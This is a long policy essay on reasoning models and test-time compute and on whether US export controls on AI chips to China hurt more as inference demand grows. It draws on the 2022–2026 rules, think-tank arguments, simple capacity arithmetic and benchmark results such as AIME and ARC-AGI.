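# Reasoning models, test-time compute and the effect of denying AI chips

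## Reasoning models, inference and the chip controls

A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to write intermediate reasoning before it gives an answer. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. The intermediate text can be many times as long as the answer, so a reasoning model usually needs far more computing power per question than earlier chatbots did. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the chips that supply this computing power. Analysts disagree about whether reasoning models make those restrictions matter more. Some argue that a chip shortage now limits how many questions a country's models can answer, or how much reasoning they can use on each. Others reply that more efficient models, shorter reasoning and other kinds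 of chip remove much of the effect.

### Tokens, training and inference

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. During training, the model processes a very large body of text while a program repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts the next token a little better. Training a leading model occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months and then ends. Inference, which means running the trained model to produce output, continues for as long as anyone uses the model, and its total cost rises with every question.

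The model produces its output one token at a time. For each new token, the chips run a pass through the model's weights, and that token becomes part of the input for the next pass. Generating twice as many tokens therefore takes roughly twice as much computation, and somewhat more when the text gets long.

Suppose a user asks for the solution to a geometry problem and the written solution takes 300 tokens. A model that answers at once makes about 300 passes. A reasoning model might first write 9,000 tokens in which it tries one approach, finds an error, starts again and checks the result. With the solution, that makes 9,300 passes, or 31 times as many. The 9,000 tokens are the reasoning trace, which many products show to the user only in summary. Real traces range from a few dozen tokens to many thousands. Researchers call the computation used to answer a query test-time compute, to distinguish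 it from the computation used in training.

### How o1 and R1 came to reason

OpenAI published few technical details of how it trained o1. *What DeepSeek r1 Means*, by the policy researcher Dean Ball (2025), reconstructs the likely method, in which a developer takes an existing language model such as GPT-4o, gives it hard problems in coding, science and mathematics, lets it write out its working, and rewards it for correct answers. Training by reward in this way is called reinforcement learning. Nobody has to write examples of good reasoning for the model to copy. Over many rounds, the reward strengthens the ways of working that tend to end in a correct answer, including writing long traces with checks and corrections.

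DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, with its weights and a paper describing much of the method. In the passage Ball quotes, DeepSeek's researchers report that the model began re-examining earlier steps and exploring alternative approaches as its test-time compute increased, although they had programmed neither behaviour. R1 matched or nearly matched o1 on graduate-level science questions, an advanced mathematics competition and a coding competition, and it cost users about one twenty-seventh as much to run. DeepSeek also published smaller distilled versions that a good laptop can run.

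The release upset assumptions about how much the chip controls were achieving. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's leading AI chips, lost more than $600 billion of market value in one day, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. Much of the alarm came from the cost of training V3, the language model underneath R1, which was about $5.6 million based on DeepSeek's reported 2.788 million chip-hours at $2 an hour. That figure excludes the purchase of the chips, the staff and the earlier experiments. The consultancy SemiAnalysis, relying on anonymous industry sources, estimated that DeepSeek and its parent company had spent $1.63 billion on servers alone. A low training cost also doesn't show what it takes to run the model for millions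 of people.

Developers soon made the length of the reasoning adjustable. OpenAI's o3-mini, released at the end of January 2025, had low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort. A month later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet let software developers cap the number of tokens in the reasoning trace. By 2026 reasoning was a standard feature of the leading models, and the user, the application or the company running the service could set the amount. A provider can therefore raise or lower compute per query, the total computation that goes into one request, without training a new model, and can lower it when it has too few chips.

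### US chip controls on China, 2022 to 2026

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that administers US export controls, issued its first broad rules on advanced computing chips for China. According to CSIS, the rules restricted chips that exceeded thresholds for both processing power and interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 and its forthcoming H100 exceeded both. Officials expected Chinese customers to use the V100, a chip from 2017, instead, and assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a better chip that complied.

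Nvidia needed much less time because it builds its chips with tiny electrical fuses that it can blow after manufacture, normally to switch off a defective part. It blew fuses on the A100 to lower the interconnect speed without changing the processing power, and sold the result in China as the A800. The H800, a similar variant of the H100, took only minor re-engineering. Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not act until October 2023.

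In October 2023, new thresholds blocked the A800 and the H800, along with comparable chips from other makers. In the year between the two rules, Nvidia's disclosed sales to China had exceeded $9 billion, including some chips of little use for AI. DeepSeek reported training V3 on H800s. CSIS and Ball both conclude that R1's success was poor evidence against the controls as such, since DeepSeek had been able to buy chips close to the best available. This is a fair point about training, but it leaves open how well Chinese companies could serve a reasoning model to the public with the chips they had.

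The H20, Nvidia's next chip for the Chinese market, had much less processing power than the H800 but kept a fast memory. The US government imposed a licence requirement on it in April 2025 and told Nvidia in July that it would grant licences, but sales barely resumed. Fortune (2025) reported in August that Nvidia had left the H20 out of its forecast because of "geopolitical issues", although its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, thought the chip could bring in as much as $5 billion in the next quarter if those issues eased. They did not ease, and by November Nvidia was describing its data-centre chip sales to China as essentially nil, according to Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025).

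**The H200.** On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a full-strength chip of the same generation as the H100 and far more capable than the H20. The US government was to receive 25% of the revenue (Nextgov, *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200*, 2026). The implementing rule, published in the Federal Register on 15 January 2026, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below two limits. The first is a "total processing performance" (trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation) of 21,000. The second is a memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip moves data between its memory and its processing units) of 6,500 gigabytes per second.

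The rule requires an exporter to certify that the sale will not delay orders from American customers, and it limits total shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what US customers have received. A laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export. The buyer must screen the people who use the chips remotely and "manage and limit" services that include both training and inference.

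Permission to sell led to few deliveries. In late February 2026 a Commerce Department official told a House committee that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). The first ones reached ByteDance and Tencent only in August, after the Chinese government approved them under its own import licences. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, adds that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation in the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, said that the company was no longer shipping them and had no current plans to resume.

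She gave no reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, points to Beijing's restrictions on H200 imports, which are meant to reduce dependence on American technology. Around 600,000 of the chips were reportedly sitting in Hong Kong while Chinese authorities withheld approval for large-scale imports, and several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. This makes it harder to judge the effect of American policy from the state of Chinese AI services, because the present shortage comes partly from compute denial (keeping AI chips or remote access to them from a country or company) and partly from China's own choice.

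**Overseas data centres, November 2026.** Until late 2026, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could often rent it. The bureau had concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion, and again in 2014, that its export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity over a network. A data centre in a third country could therefore let Chinese customers remotely use chips that could not be shipped to them without a licence, as the law firm Wiley notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

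*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security filed on 16 November 2026, narrows that opening. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a significant volume of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or in one of a group of arms-embargoed countries that includes China. The bureau will review applications case by case. An operator that starts to serve such customers after the chips have arrived also needs a licence. An operator that was already serving them before the rule has until mid-February 2027, 90 days after the rule's effective date, to obtain one. The requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, such as software that picks products for online shoppers.

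"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance, at one data centre or across several that work as a unit, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H200 rates at about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them, far fewer than the 10,000 that individual Chinese companies have imported. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion, with an exception for American companies. It also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that the government never enforced.

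The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It is "interim final", which means that it already binds companies, but the bureau is collecting comments until 19 January 2027 and may still amend it. How much computing power the rule will remove from Chinese companies depends on how many licences the bureau grants and how well it can trace the real customer behind a rental contract, neither of which is known yet.

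### The question

The case for the controls rested at first mainly on training. A limit on interconnect speed makes most sense if the aim is to hinder training, because thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly to train one large model. Even the opening summary of the November 2026 rule gives its purpose as hindering Chinese companies in training advanced models, though its background section mentions computing power for "training or running" them. Training a model requires enough chips for one long job, and a later shortage cannot take away a model that a company has already trained, or downloaded after somebody else released it. Running a model requires computation continuously, and the amount grows with the number of users and, since o1, with the amount of reasoning each of them gets. Ball argued within days of R1's release that the controls were never likely to stop a Chinese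 company from reaching a given test score, and that their real target was the capacity to serve AI to millions or billions of people. In November 2026 Chinese users reported that DeepSeek had put new limits on those who do not pay, which Lim (2026), in *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*, attributes to scarce computing power. How much more does a country lose without the chips if their main use is shifting from making models to running them, and each answer takes many times more computation than it did in 2023?

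## How more compute per query could raise the cost of chip denial

The argument that reasoning models make chip denial more costly has five premises. Its advocates rarely list all five together, and most focus on one or two.

1. Answers improve when a model uses more compute per query.
2. Many valuable uses of AI need much more compute per query than ordinary chat does.
3. Serving capacity is scarce and depends on chips. (Serving capacity means the tokens per second that a stock of chips can produce for a stated model, speed and context length, the amount of text the model has to take into account.)
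4. Compute denial reduces the serving capacity of the target country.
5. Gains in efficiency do not cancel that loss.

Together these premises imply that denial lowers delivered capability, meaning the quality of the answers users get and the number of queries answered. They do not imply that denial does more harm than it did before o1, because a country short of chips in 2023 would also have had trouble serving an ordinary chatbot to its whole population. Reasoning makes denial more harmful only if the same loss of chips lowers delivered capability more when each query takes more tokens, and most versions of the argument assume this without support.

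### Who argues it

In *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, a conversation published by the newsletter ChinaTalk as 2024 was ending, Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, describes a model that used to respond in one second and now takes ten. For those ten seconds it occupies GPUs, the processors that do most AI work, and nobody else can use them. ChinaTalk's Jordan Schneider draws the conclusion most directly, saying that the trend "makes the case for export controls even stronger", and Heim agrees. Heim's description simplifies a little, since a server works on many users' requests at once and a longer reasoning trace ties up only a share of a chip. But the total work still rises with the number of tokens.

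Heim has made the case elsewhere with different emphases. In RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), Ashley Lin and Heim note that o1 and R1 improve with more compute during deployment as well as in training, and argue that the controls should therefore cover chips with high memory bandwidth, which suit deployment. They also give the usual defence of the premise about efficiency, that more efficient methods make a lead in chips more valuable because the leader can apply them on a larger scale. Heim and Huang, in *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss*, add that AI companies typically used 60 to 80% of their compute for deployment even before reasoning models arrived. They think controls have trouble stopping any single training run and do more to limit how many people a company can serve. Their percentage implies that a chip shortage would already have affected mainly inference in 2023, which is evidence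 against the view that inference became important only with o1.

Other versions of the argument don't depend on long reasoning. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares AI systems to "virtual employees" and argues that the United States, with roughly ten times China's compute, can run proportionally more of them. In a Carnegie Endowment (2025) interview, Sam Winter-Levy likewise says that a developer with more chips can deploy its most capable models more widely. Both claims are plausible, but they would apply equally to models that answer without long reasoning, as models did in 2023.

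The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, put more weight on how inference helps develop the next model. Shortly before the licence requirement of April 2025, IFP opposed the pending sale of more than 1.3 million H20s, worth over $16 billion, to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. It pointed out that developers now use inference to generate training data and carry out reinforcement learning, as well as to improve a finished model's answers. It also argued that Nvidia could sell every chip it could make, so each manufacturing slot used for a Chinese order was lost to American buyers. If so, denial increases American capacity as well as reducing China's.

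Venkat Somala, in *Ban the H20*, reached the same recommendation from nearly the opposite view of the facts. Somala, who had worked for the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, argued that the shift to inference favoured China because the controls at the time targeted training. Chinese companies could still buy the H20, they held large stocks of older Nvidia chips, and many had idle clusters after they gave up on building their own language models in the rush of 2023. Scattered clusters are poor for training a large model but good enough for running one. Somala calculated that if the controls left China with one fifteenth of the American hardware, but its models were 30 times as efficient, it could run twice as much inference as the United States.

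The factor of 30 is close to the 27-fold price difference between R1 and o1, which compares only two models from two companies. RAND's February commentary had already cautioned that DeepSeek's profit margins might be thin. American companies could also adopt DeepSeek's published techniques, which would restore the full fifteenfold gap in hardware.

Lin and Heim treat the H20 as a gap in controls that otherwise work to America's advantage, whereas Somala thinks China gains from the shift to inference as long as the controls stay as they are. The licence requirement of April 2025 addressed the H20 but not the older chips and idle clusters already in China, which matter a good deal to whether there is a shortage at all.

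### What "amplify" means

Longer reasoning amplifies compute denial if the same percentage cut in a country's chips reduces delivered capability more when queries need many tokens than when they need few. This comparison holds the users, the model and the size of the cut fixed. If American policy removes a larger share of China's chips in 2027 than it did in 2023, the larger cut will increase the loss regardless of reasoning length.

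Longer reasoning reduces the number of queries each chip can answer in every country, so it does not by itself change the relative advantage of having more chips. Suppose one fleet of chips can produce 20 trillion tokens a day and another can produce 2 trillion. At 500 tokens per query, they can answer 40 billion and 4 billion queries a day. At 5,000 tokens, they can answer 4 billion and 400 million, so the ratio is still ten to one. The ratio also stays the same if queries remain short and users on both sides send ten times as many. Any increase in the effect of chip denial must therefore have another cause.

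It comes from the limit on demand. People ask a finite number of questions, and chips beyond those needed to answer them add nothing for the moment. Let C be the number of tokens a fleet can produce in a day, Q the number of queries that users send, and t the number of tokens each query needs. The share of queries that the fleet can answer in full is

s = min(1, C / (Q × t))

The share cannot rise above 1, so chips beyond those needed to answer every query do not raise it. While Q × t is below C, the country can lose some chips and still answer every query. Once Q × t exceeds C, each lost chip reduces the number of queries it can answer. An increase in t can push a country into this shortage, and a small fleet reaches it sooner than a large one.

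### Two fleets and a billion queries

Suppose users send one billion queries a day. The large fleet of 20 trillion tokens is what a country would have without denial, and the small fleet of 2 trillion is what denial leaves it. (The arithmetic is the same if the fleets belong to two rival countries with equal demand.)

| Tokens each query needs | Daily demand in tokens | Large fleet | Small fleet | Tokens per query, large to small |
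|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.5 trillion | serves everyone | serves everyone | equal |
| 10,000 | 10 trillion | serves everyone | serves 20% of queries, or gives each 2,000 tokens | 5 to 1 |
| 50,000 | 50 trillion | serves 40% of queries, or gives each 20,000 tokens | serves 4% of queries, or gives each 2,000 tokens | 10 to 1 |

At 500 tokens per query, users don't notice that denial has removed 90% of the chips, because even the small fleet is running at a quarter of its capacity. The small fleet reaches its limit at 2,000 tokens per query. Beyond that, the gap between the fleets widens steadily, because only the large fleet can still give every query what it needs. At 20,000 tokens, the large fleet reaches its limit too. It then delivers ten times as many tokens as the small fleet, which matches the ratio of their chips, and that ratio stays the same as queries need more tokens.

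To convert the token ratio into a difference in quality, suppose that each doubling of the tokens adds a fixed number of points to a test score, roughly the pattern OpenAI reported for o1 on a mathematics competition. Users then lose that number of points for each doubling they miss, and the number of missed doublings is log₂ of the token ratio. At 10,000 tokens that is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 doublings, and at 50,000 it is log₂ 10, or about 3.3. If each doubling added four points, users of the small fleet would score about 9 points lower in the first case and 13 in the second. The loss would not exceed about 13 points however long the ideal trace became.

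Counting answers instead of points gives a less tidy result. When each query needs 20,000 tokens, the large fleet answers all one billion queries in full and the small fleet answers 100 million, so denial prevents 900 million answers a day. At 50,000 tokens, the fleets answer 400 million and 40 million, so denial prevents 360 million. The gap shrinks because the large fleet can no longer answer every query either. On either measure, more compute per query amplifies the loss from denial as capacity goes from ample to scarce, but stops doing so once the country would be short of capacity even with all the chips it wanted.

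Longer traces can open the whole tenfold gap only if the country still had spare chips under the controls before those traces arrived. If denial had already left it short of chips in 2023, part of the gap existed before o1, and longer traces could add only the rest. Miller told ChinaTalk that renting GPUs was reportedly cheaper in China than in the United States. He found this surprising for a country supposedly short of them, and took it to mean that either there was no shortage or demand was weak. Somala's idle clusters also suggest spare capacity. But the limits DeepSeek imposed in November 2026 suggest scarcity. According to Lim, they cut off long conversations and cap both daily use and input length. A move from spare capacity to shortage would produce both observations, though cheap rentals across a market and the rationing of one free service measure different things.

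The table assumes that every query needs the same amount of reasoning, but in a real service the amount would vary. Toby Ord of Oxford University points out in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that a provider can spend 1,000 times the normal amount on a deep mathematical problem and nothing extra on an intuitive one. If a tenth of the billion queries need 10,000 tokens and the rest need 500, demand is 1.45 trillion tokens a day, which the small fleet can meet. The fleet runs short only when the hard queries exceed about 16% of the total.

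A few very large jobs can have the same effect as many moderately long ones. If 1% of the queries go to software agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps, and each agent uses a million tokens, those agents alone need 10 trillion tokens a day. Only the large fleet can supply that. Somala expects demand of this kind from agents, which have to keep running the model as they deal with tools and databases, and from AI systems that do AI research. The argument therefore depends mainly on the premise that valuable uses need much more compute. If long reasoning remains a specialist tool for one question in twenty, a country with a tenth of the chips may never run short of compute.

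A provider's best response to a shortage also depends on the kind of task. When extra tokens improve an answer gradually, it makes sense to give every query 2,000 tokens and accept somewhat worse answers. But if a task fails below 10,000 tokens, as a half-finished software repair would, splitting the tokens evenly makes all billion queries fail, so the provider does better to serve one query in five and refuse the rest.

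A chip shortage would do little to hinder a government that wants the best available answers to a few questions. A thousand problems at 100 million tokens each take 0.1 trillion tokens, or 5% of the small fleet's daily output. Similarly, Heim and Huang expect limited compute to obstruct uses that need large-scale deployment, such as mass surveillance, and to matter less for single-user applications. The amplification argument concerns how widely a state can use AI, so it gives no reason to think that denial keeps a hostile state from doing one dangerous thing well.

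Research demand for compute is not limited in the way that user demand is limited by the number of questions people ask. A laboratory can nearly always use more chips to run another experiment or generate more training data, so losing chips sets back its research from the start, however long the reasoning traces are. Heim told ChinaTalk that a company with ten times a competitor's compute has in effect ten times as many AI agents working on its research. A laboratory that loses chips therefore loses research capacity in proportion, and longer traces do not increase that proportion. But with reasoning models, chips that are good at inference now also help to make models, as IFP argued about the H20, so a ban on such chips affects more of a laboratory's work than it would have in 2022.

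Heim adds that a company that can support only one million users, when it might have had ten million, collects less data and earns less money, so it buys fewer chips for the next round. Over several years, this feedback could turn a fixed percentage cut into a growing one. But it requires an existing shortage, and it weakens if a state or a rich parent company pays for the chips regardless of what the service earns.

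### How much capacity denial removes

The example's ten-to-one ratio follows Heim's rough figure for the United States and China. Other estimates range widely, partly because they count different things. A chart in the RAND commentary that uses the tenfold figure gives the United States 77% of some total capacity and China 12%, or about six to one. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators (chips specialised for AI) at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, or about three to one. According to the paper, the gap in computing power is probably larger.

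IFP estimated that the American advantage in chips made in 2026 alone would be 21 to 49 times if China received no exported or smuggled chips, but only 1.2 to 6.7 times if Nvidia could sell the H200 to China without restriction. The total stock of working chips changes more slowly than one year's supply because it includes chips that companies bought in earlier years.

None of these ratios measures the effect of denial, because China might well have had fewer AI chips than the United States even under free trade. Miller observed that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had not raised their spending on AI infrastructure as steadily as Google or Microsoft, and suggested that the reasons included doubts about demand and fear of the Chinese regulator. Measuring the effect of denial requires comparing China with and without the controls, or at least under stricter and looser ones.

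Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, compares the computing power installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad. Under a transactional policy, which would route Chinese customers through American cloud companies, the gap peaks at seven to one in 2027. If Washington instead strictly enforces its rules against smuggling and foreign rentals and withdraws the H200 licences, the gap that year is twelve to one. Because the American total is much the same in both cases, strict enforcement would leave Chinese companies with about 58% of the compute they would have in 2027 under the transactional policy.

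In the two-fleet example, that cuts the small fleet's output from 2 trillion tokens a day to about 1.2 trillion. At 500 tokens per query, it can still serve everyone. At 10,000 tokens, it can fully answer 12% of queries instead of 20%, or give each query roughly 1,200 tokens instead of 2,000. This difference is less than one doubling of tokens, compared with 3.3 doublings for the whole tenfold gap. The difference between the policies could grow. Rhodium projects that if China's own chip production expands slowly, the gap in 2030 will be 17 to 1 under the strict policy and 5 to 1 under the transactional one. If production expands quickly, the gaps will be 5 to 1 and 3 to 1. How much the choice of policy matters therefore depends heavily on how fast Chinese chipmakers expand, which Washington can hinder but does not control.

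Companies also choose how much of their total compute to spend on serving users. A company that devotes 60% of its chips to deployment could raise its serving capacity by two thirds if it stopped all training and research, while one that devotes 80% could raise it by a quarter. Both gains are smaller than a doubling, and the company would have to give up work on its next model. Still, a company short of chips may protect its users for a while by running fewer experiments, so the shortage need not appear first in the service the public sees.

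The remaining premise, that efficiency does not cancel the loss, is less secure than its defenders suggest. Heim and Huang distinguish an "access effect", by which cheaper methods let a small company reach a given capability, from a "performance effect", by which a company with more chips uses the same methods to build something stronger. Both effects are real, but they may differ in size. Suppose a shared improvement halves the tokens needed for a good answer, from 10,000 to 5,000. The small fleet goes from serving 20% of queries to serving 40%. The large fleet was already serving every query, so it gains nothing until its owners find a use for the tokens they have saved. Shared efficiency thus eases the small fleet's shortage in the same range where longer reasoning had worsened it. The premise holds if new uses absorb the savings about as fast as they appear, which is an empirical question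 about demand.

### Model weights without chips

Ord does not mention export controls in his February 2025 paper, but he reaches a related conclusion, that having a model's weights matters less if most further progress comes from running models for longer. He imagines that training stops growing at about the level of GPT-4 while inference for each task grows a hundredfold. Someone who steals the weights would save the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, a cost that has been falling by a factor of about four each year, but would still have to pay for all the inference.

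The paper's appendix gives the arithmetic. Let N be the number of parameters (weights) in the model, D the number of tokens in its training data, d the number of times people use it, and I the number of tokens it generates each time. Leaving aside later stages of training, the total computation over the model's life is roughly

C ≈ N × D + d × N × I

where C now means computation, not a fleet's daily output. The left-hand term is training and the right-hand one is deployment. N appears in both, so deployment overtakes training once the model has generated more tokens than it trained on, that is, when d × I exceeds D. Ord takes D to be about 10 trillion for a model like GPT-4. With a billion queries a day at 500 tokens, deployment catches up after 20 days. At 10,000 tokens it takes one day. (The formula leaves out constants. Training needs about three times as much arithmetic per token as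 generation, which would make these figures 60 days and three.) At that rate the training that a thief avoids is worth only a few days of service.

The same logic applies to open weights. Anyone can download R1, but the downloader's chips determine how many people can use it and how much reasoning they get. Heim said in the ChinaTalk conversation that someone who obtains a weights file can reduce or even bypass the need for GPUs, and that such leaks undermine the export controls. He is right about the chips needed to train a model but, by Ord's argument, largely wrong about the chips needed to serve it. His claim also fits poorly with his own point about supporting one million users when there might have been ten.

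Ord's reasoning also applies to the leader. A company that has just finished training a model can use the same chips to run copies of it. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord calculates that if each task needs 100 times as much inference, the company can run the model on only 1% as many tasks. He therefore expects the first systems of human-level ability to have a weaker immediate effect on the world than people had assumed, wherever they appear. An American lead in chips would reduce this limit but not remove it.

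Ord revised the paper in October 2025 and made it more cautious. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord 2025) says that scaling inference would "somewhat" reduce the value of securing weights and the importance of open weights, a qualifier absent from the February text. Its example now uses a model at the level of GPT-5. The revision also makes an exception for people who want high performance on a few tasks, such as finding information for a chemical or biological weapon. They have no users to serve, and extra inference lets them get the performance they need from more models than before. The February paper raised the same possibility when discussing legal thresholds for training compute, but did not apply it to stolen weights.

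The revision also discusses export controls, and appears to contradict Schneider. Training a leading model favours one enormous data centre, while inference can run in many smaller ones in different places. Because more companies can then supply the computing power, Ord expects customer checks, monitoring of data centres and chip export controls to be "less effective in controlling AI diffusion". Much of the conflict arises because they want the controls to do different things. Ord is concerned with whether a government can keep a capability from certain actors altogether, which a modest number of chips in an obscure building is enough to prevent. Schneider and Heim are concerned with how much AI a whole country can use, and a modest number of chips adds little to that.

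Ord's point still bears on the premise that denial reduces serving capacity, because capacity from many small suppliers is harder to take away. The threshold in the remote-access rule of November 2026, roughly 760 H200s, applies to one data centre or to several that work as a unit. Training across separate sites below that size would be slow and difficult, but inference is easy to divide because one user's query seldom has to wait for another's. A Chinese company that rented 700 chips at each of a dozen unconnected sites could serve its customers from all of them. The rule leaves the Bureau of Industry and Security to decide whether to treat those sites as a single unit.

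## What extra compute per query buys

Answers improve with more compute per query on most of the tasks researchers have measured, but the size of the gain varies widely. In one long cybersecurity exercise, no model succeeded until its budget reached 30 million tokens. On a set of medical questions, a budget 600 times as large made almost no difference. The gain also depends on how the model uses the extra tokens.

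### Four ways to use the compute

A model can write a longer reasoning trace, which serves as scratch paper for intermediate results and corrections.

The provider can also run the same question many times in parallel. The software picks each token partly at random, so the attempts differ, and a hard problem may yield one good solution among many bad ones. The provider can then select an answer by majority vote, by using a second model trained to score answers, or by a direct test such as running the code.

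Search scores solutions before they are finished. In a beam search, one model writes several versions of the first step, a scoring model rates them, and the first model continues from the best few. This saves the tokens that parallel attempts use to finish solutions that went wrong at the start.

An agent uses its compute to take many steps with tools. It might run a program, read the error message, edit a file and run the program again. This gives the model information it could not have reached by reasoning alone. The record of a long session eventually exceeds the amount of text the model can take in, so the software replaces the older part with a summary, a process developers call compaction.

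### The first measurements

On the 2024 AIME, a 15-question exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% with a majority vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts. A chart in the same announcement shows o1's accuracy rising by roughly the same amount each time test-time compute was multiplied by a given factor. Voting helped much less on graduate-level science questions, where 64 attempts raised o1's score from 77.3% to 78.0%.

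A month before o1 appeared, Snell, Lee and colleagues examined when extra inference can replace a larger model (*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, 2024). They tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 500 questions from MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems, and sorted the questions into five levels of difficulty by how often the model solved each one in 2,048 attempts. On the easier questions, the model did best by revising one answer repeatedly, probably because its first try was already close. Harder questions needed a mix of revisions and fresh attempts. Choosing the method by difficulty matched the accuracy of picking the best of many attempts, with as little as a quarter of the compute.

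They then compared the small model, given extra inference compute, with a model about 14 times larger, holding the total compute for training and use equal. The small model often did better on easy and medium problems, but not on the hardest ones, where the larger model did better. With heavy use, the larger model became the better choice for hard questions, because the saving from a smaller training run does not grow with the number of queries. Ord told 80,000 Hours that a company that gets the benefit of ten times more pre-training from inference instead uses ten times as much compute on every query. A country that serves a billion queries a day therefore can't treat long reasoning as a low-compute substitute for a better model.

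Later work on the same kind of problem found that extra compute per query could make up for an even larger gap in model size. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with one billion parameters outscored one with 405 billion on a 500-problem version of MATH, after the researchers fitted the method to the model, the scorer and the difficulty of the problem. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) generated more than 30 billion tokens with eight open models. They found that no single method was always best, but that results from the best method for a given type of model kept improving as the compute budget grew.

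### Why checkable answers gain more from repeated attempts

Suppose a model solves a certain problem in 2% of its attempts and gives one particular wrong answer in 30%. If p is the chance that a single attempt is right, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, 100 independent attempts have an 87% chance of including the right answer, and a computer that can test each answer will find it. If one wrong answer comes up much more often than the right one, a majority vote will almost always choose the wrong answer, and more attempts make this more likely. Voting helps when the right answer is the model's most common one, even if most attempts miss it.

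In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues had a small version of Llama 3, Meta's open model, attempt 128 MATH problems up to 10,000 times each. The share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% after 100 attempts to 98.4% after 10,000. But when a majority vote or a scoring model had to pick the final answer, the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

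Computer code is easier to check, because a program can run tests on every attempt. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bug reports, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 repaired 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt per bug and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time repaired 43%. With five attempts, the DeepSeek model repaired 29.6%, compared with 24% for one attempt by GPT-4o, and cost less than a third as much. A programmer with a new bug may have no test for a correct repair, so the 56% is closer to an upper limit than to what users would get.

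Scoring models are a weaker substitute for a real test. When Snell and colleagues gave beam search more compute on easy problems, accuracy fell. The search had found solutions that the scoring model scored too highly, including some that ended in repetitive, empty steps.

### The o3 runs and the logarithmic curve

In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation tested a preview version of OpenAI's o3 on 100 private puzzles from ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), o3 solved 75.7% of them with six attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024, using about 172 times the compute. The smaller run used 33.5 million tokens and the larger one 5.7 billion. Both averaged about 56,000 tokens per attempt, so the extra compute went into more attempts rather than longer reasoning traces.

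These two results are enough to draw a simple logarithmic curve. If c is the compute as a multiple of the smaller run, then

score ≈ 75.7 + 5.3 × log₁₀(c)

Ten times the compute gives about 81%, and a hundred times gives about 86%. Each additional point multiplies the compute by roughly 1.55. At the prices ARC Prize later applied, the smaller run cost $26 per puzzle, so the first extra point costs about $14 per puzzle and the last one before 87.5% costs about $1,600. People solve these puzzles for around $5 each. (Two results can't establish the shape of a curve, and this one has to flatten before it reaches 100%.)

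In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord objected that charts of such results make exponentially rising compute look like a reassuring straight line, because each step on the horizontal axis multiplies the compute. Brute force typically needs exponentially more compute, and the repeated-sampling curves of Brown and colleagues look much like OpenAI's chart for o1. Ord guessed that o1 did better than brute force, but outsiders couldn't tell because OpenAI had left the numbers off the axis. He would count it as substantial progress if a new model's curve rose more steeply or levelled off at a higher score.

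When the curve is flat, a provider also loses little if it has to cut compute per query. On the o3 curve, a tenfold cut lowers the score by about five points, whether from 1,000 attempts to 100 or from 100 to 10. That is 1.6 points per halving, well below the four points assumed in the two-fleet example. Because a country can do without compute that adds little, Ord's criticism weakens the case for chip denial as well as the excitement about o3.

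This conclusion depends on the last few percentage points being worth no more than the others. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* raises the possibility that a $100,000 query could solve an open research problem that a $100 query can't. In that case, a percentage score would be a poor measure of what the user loses.

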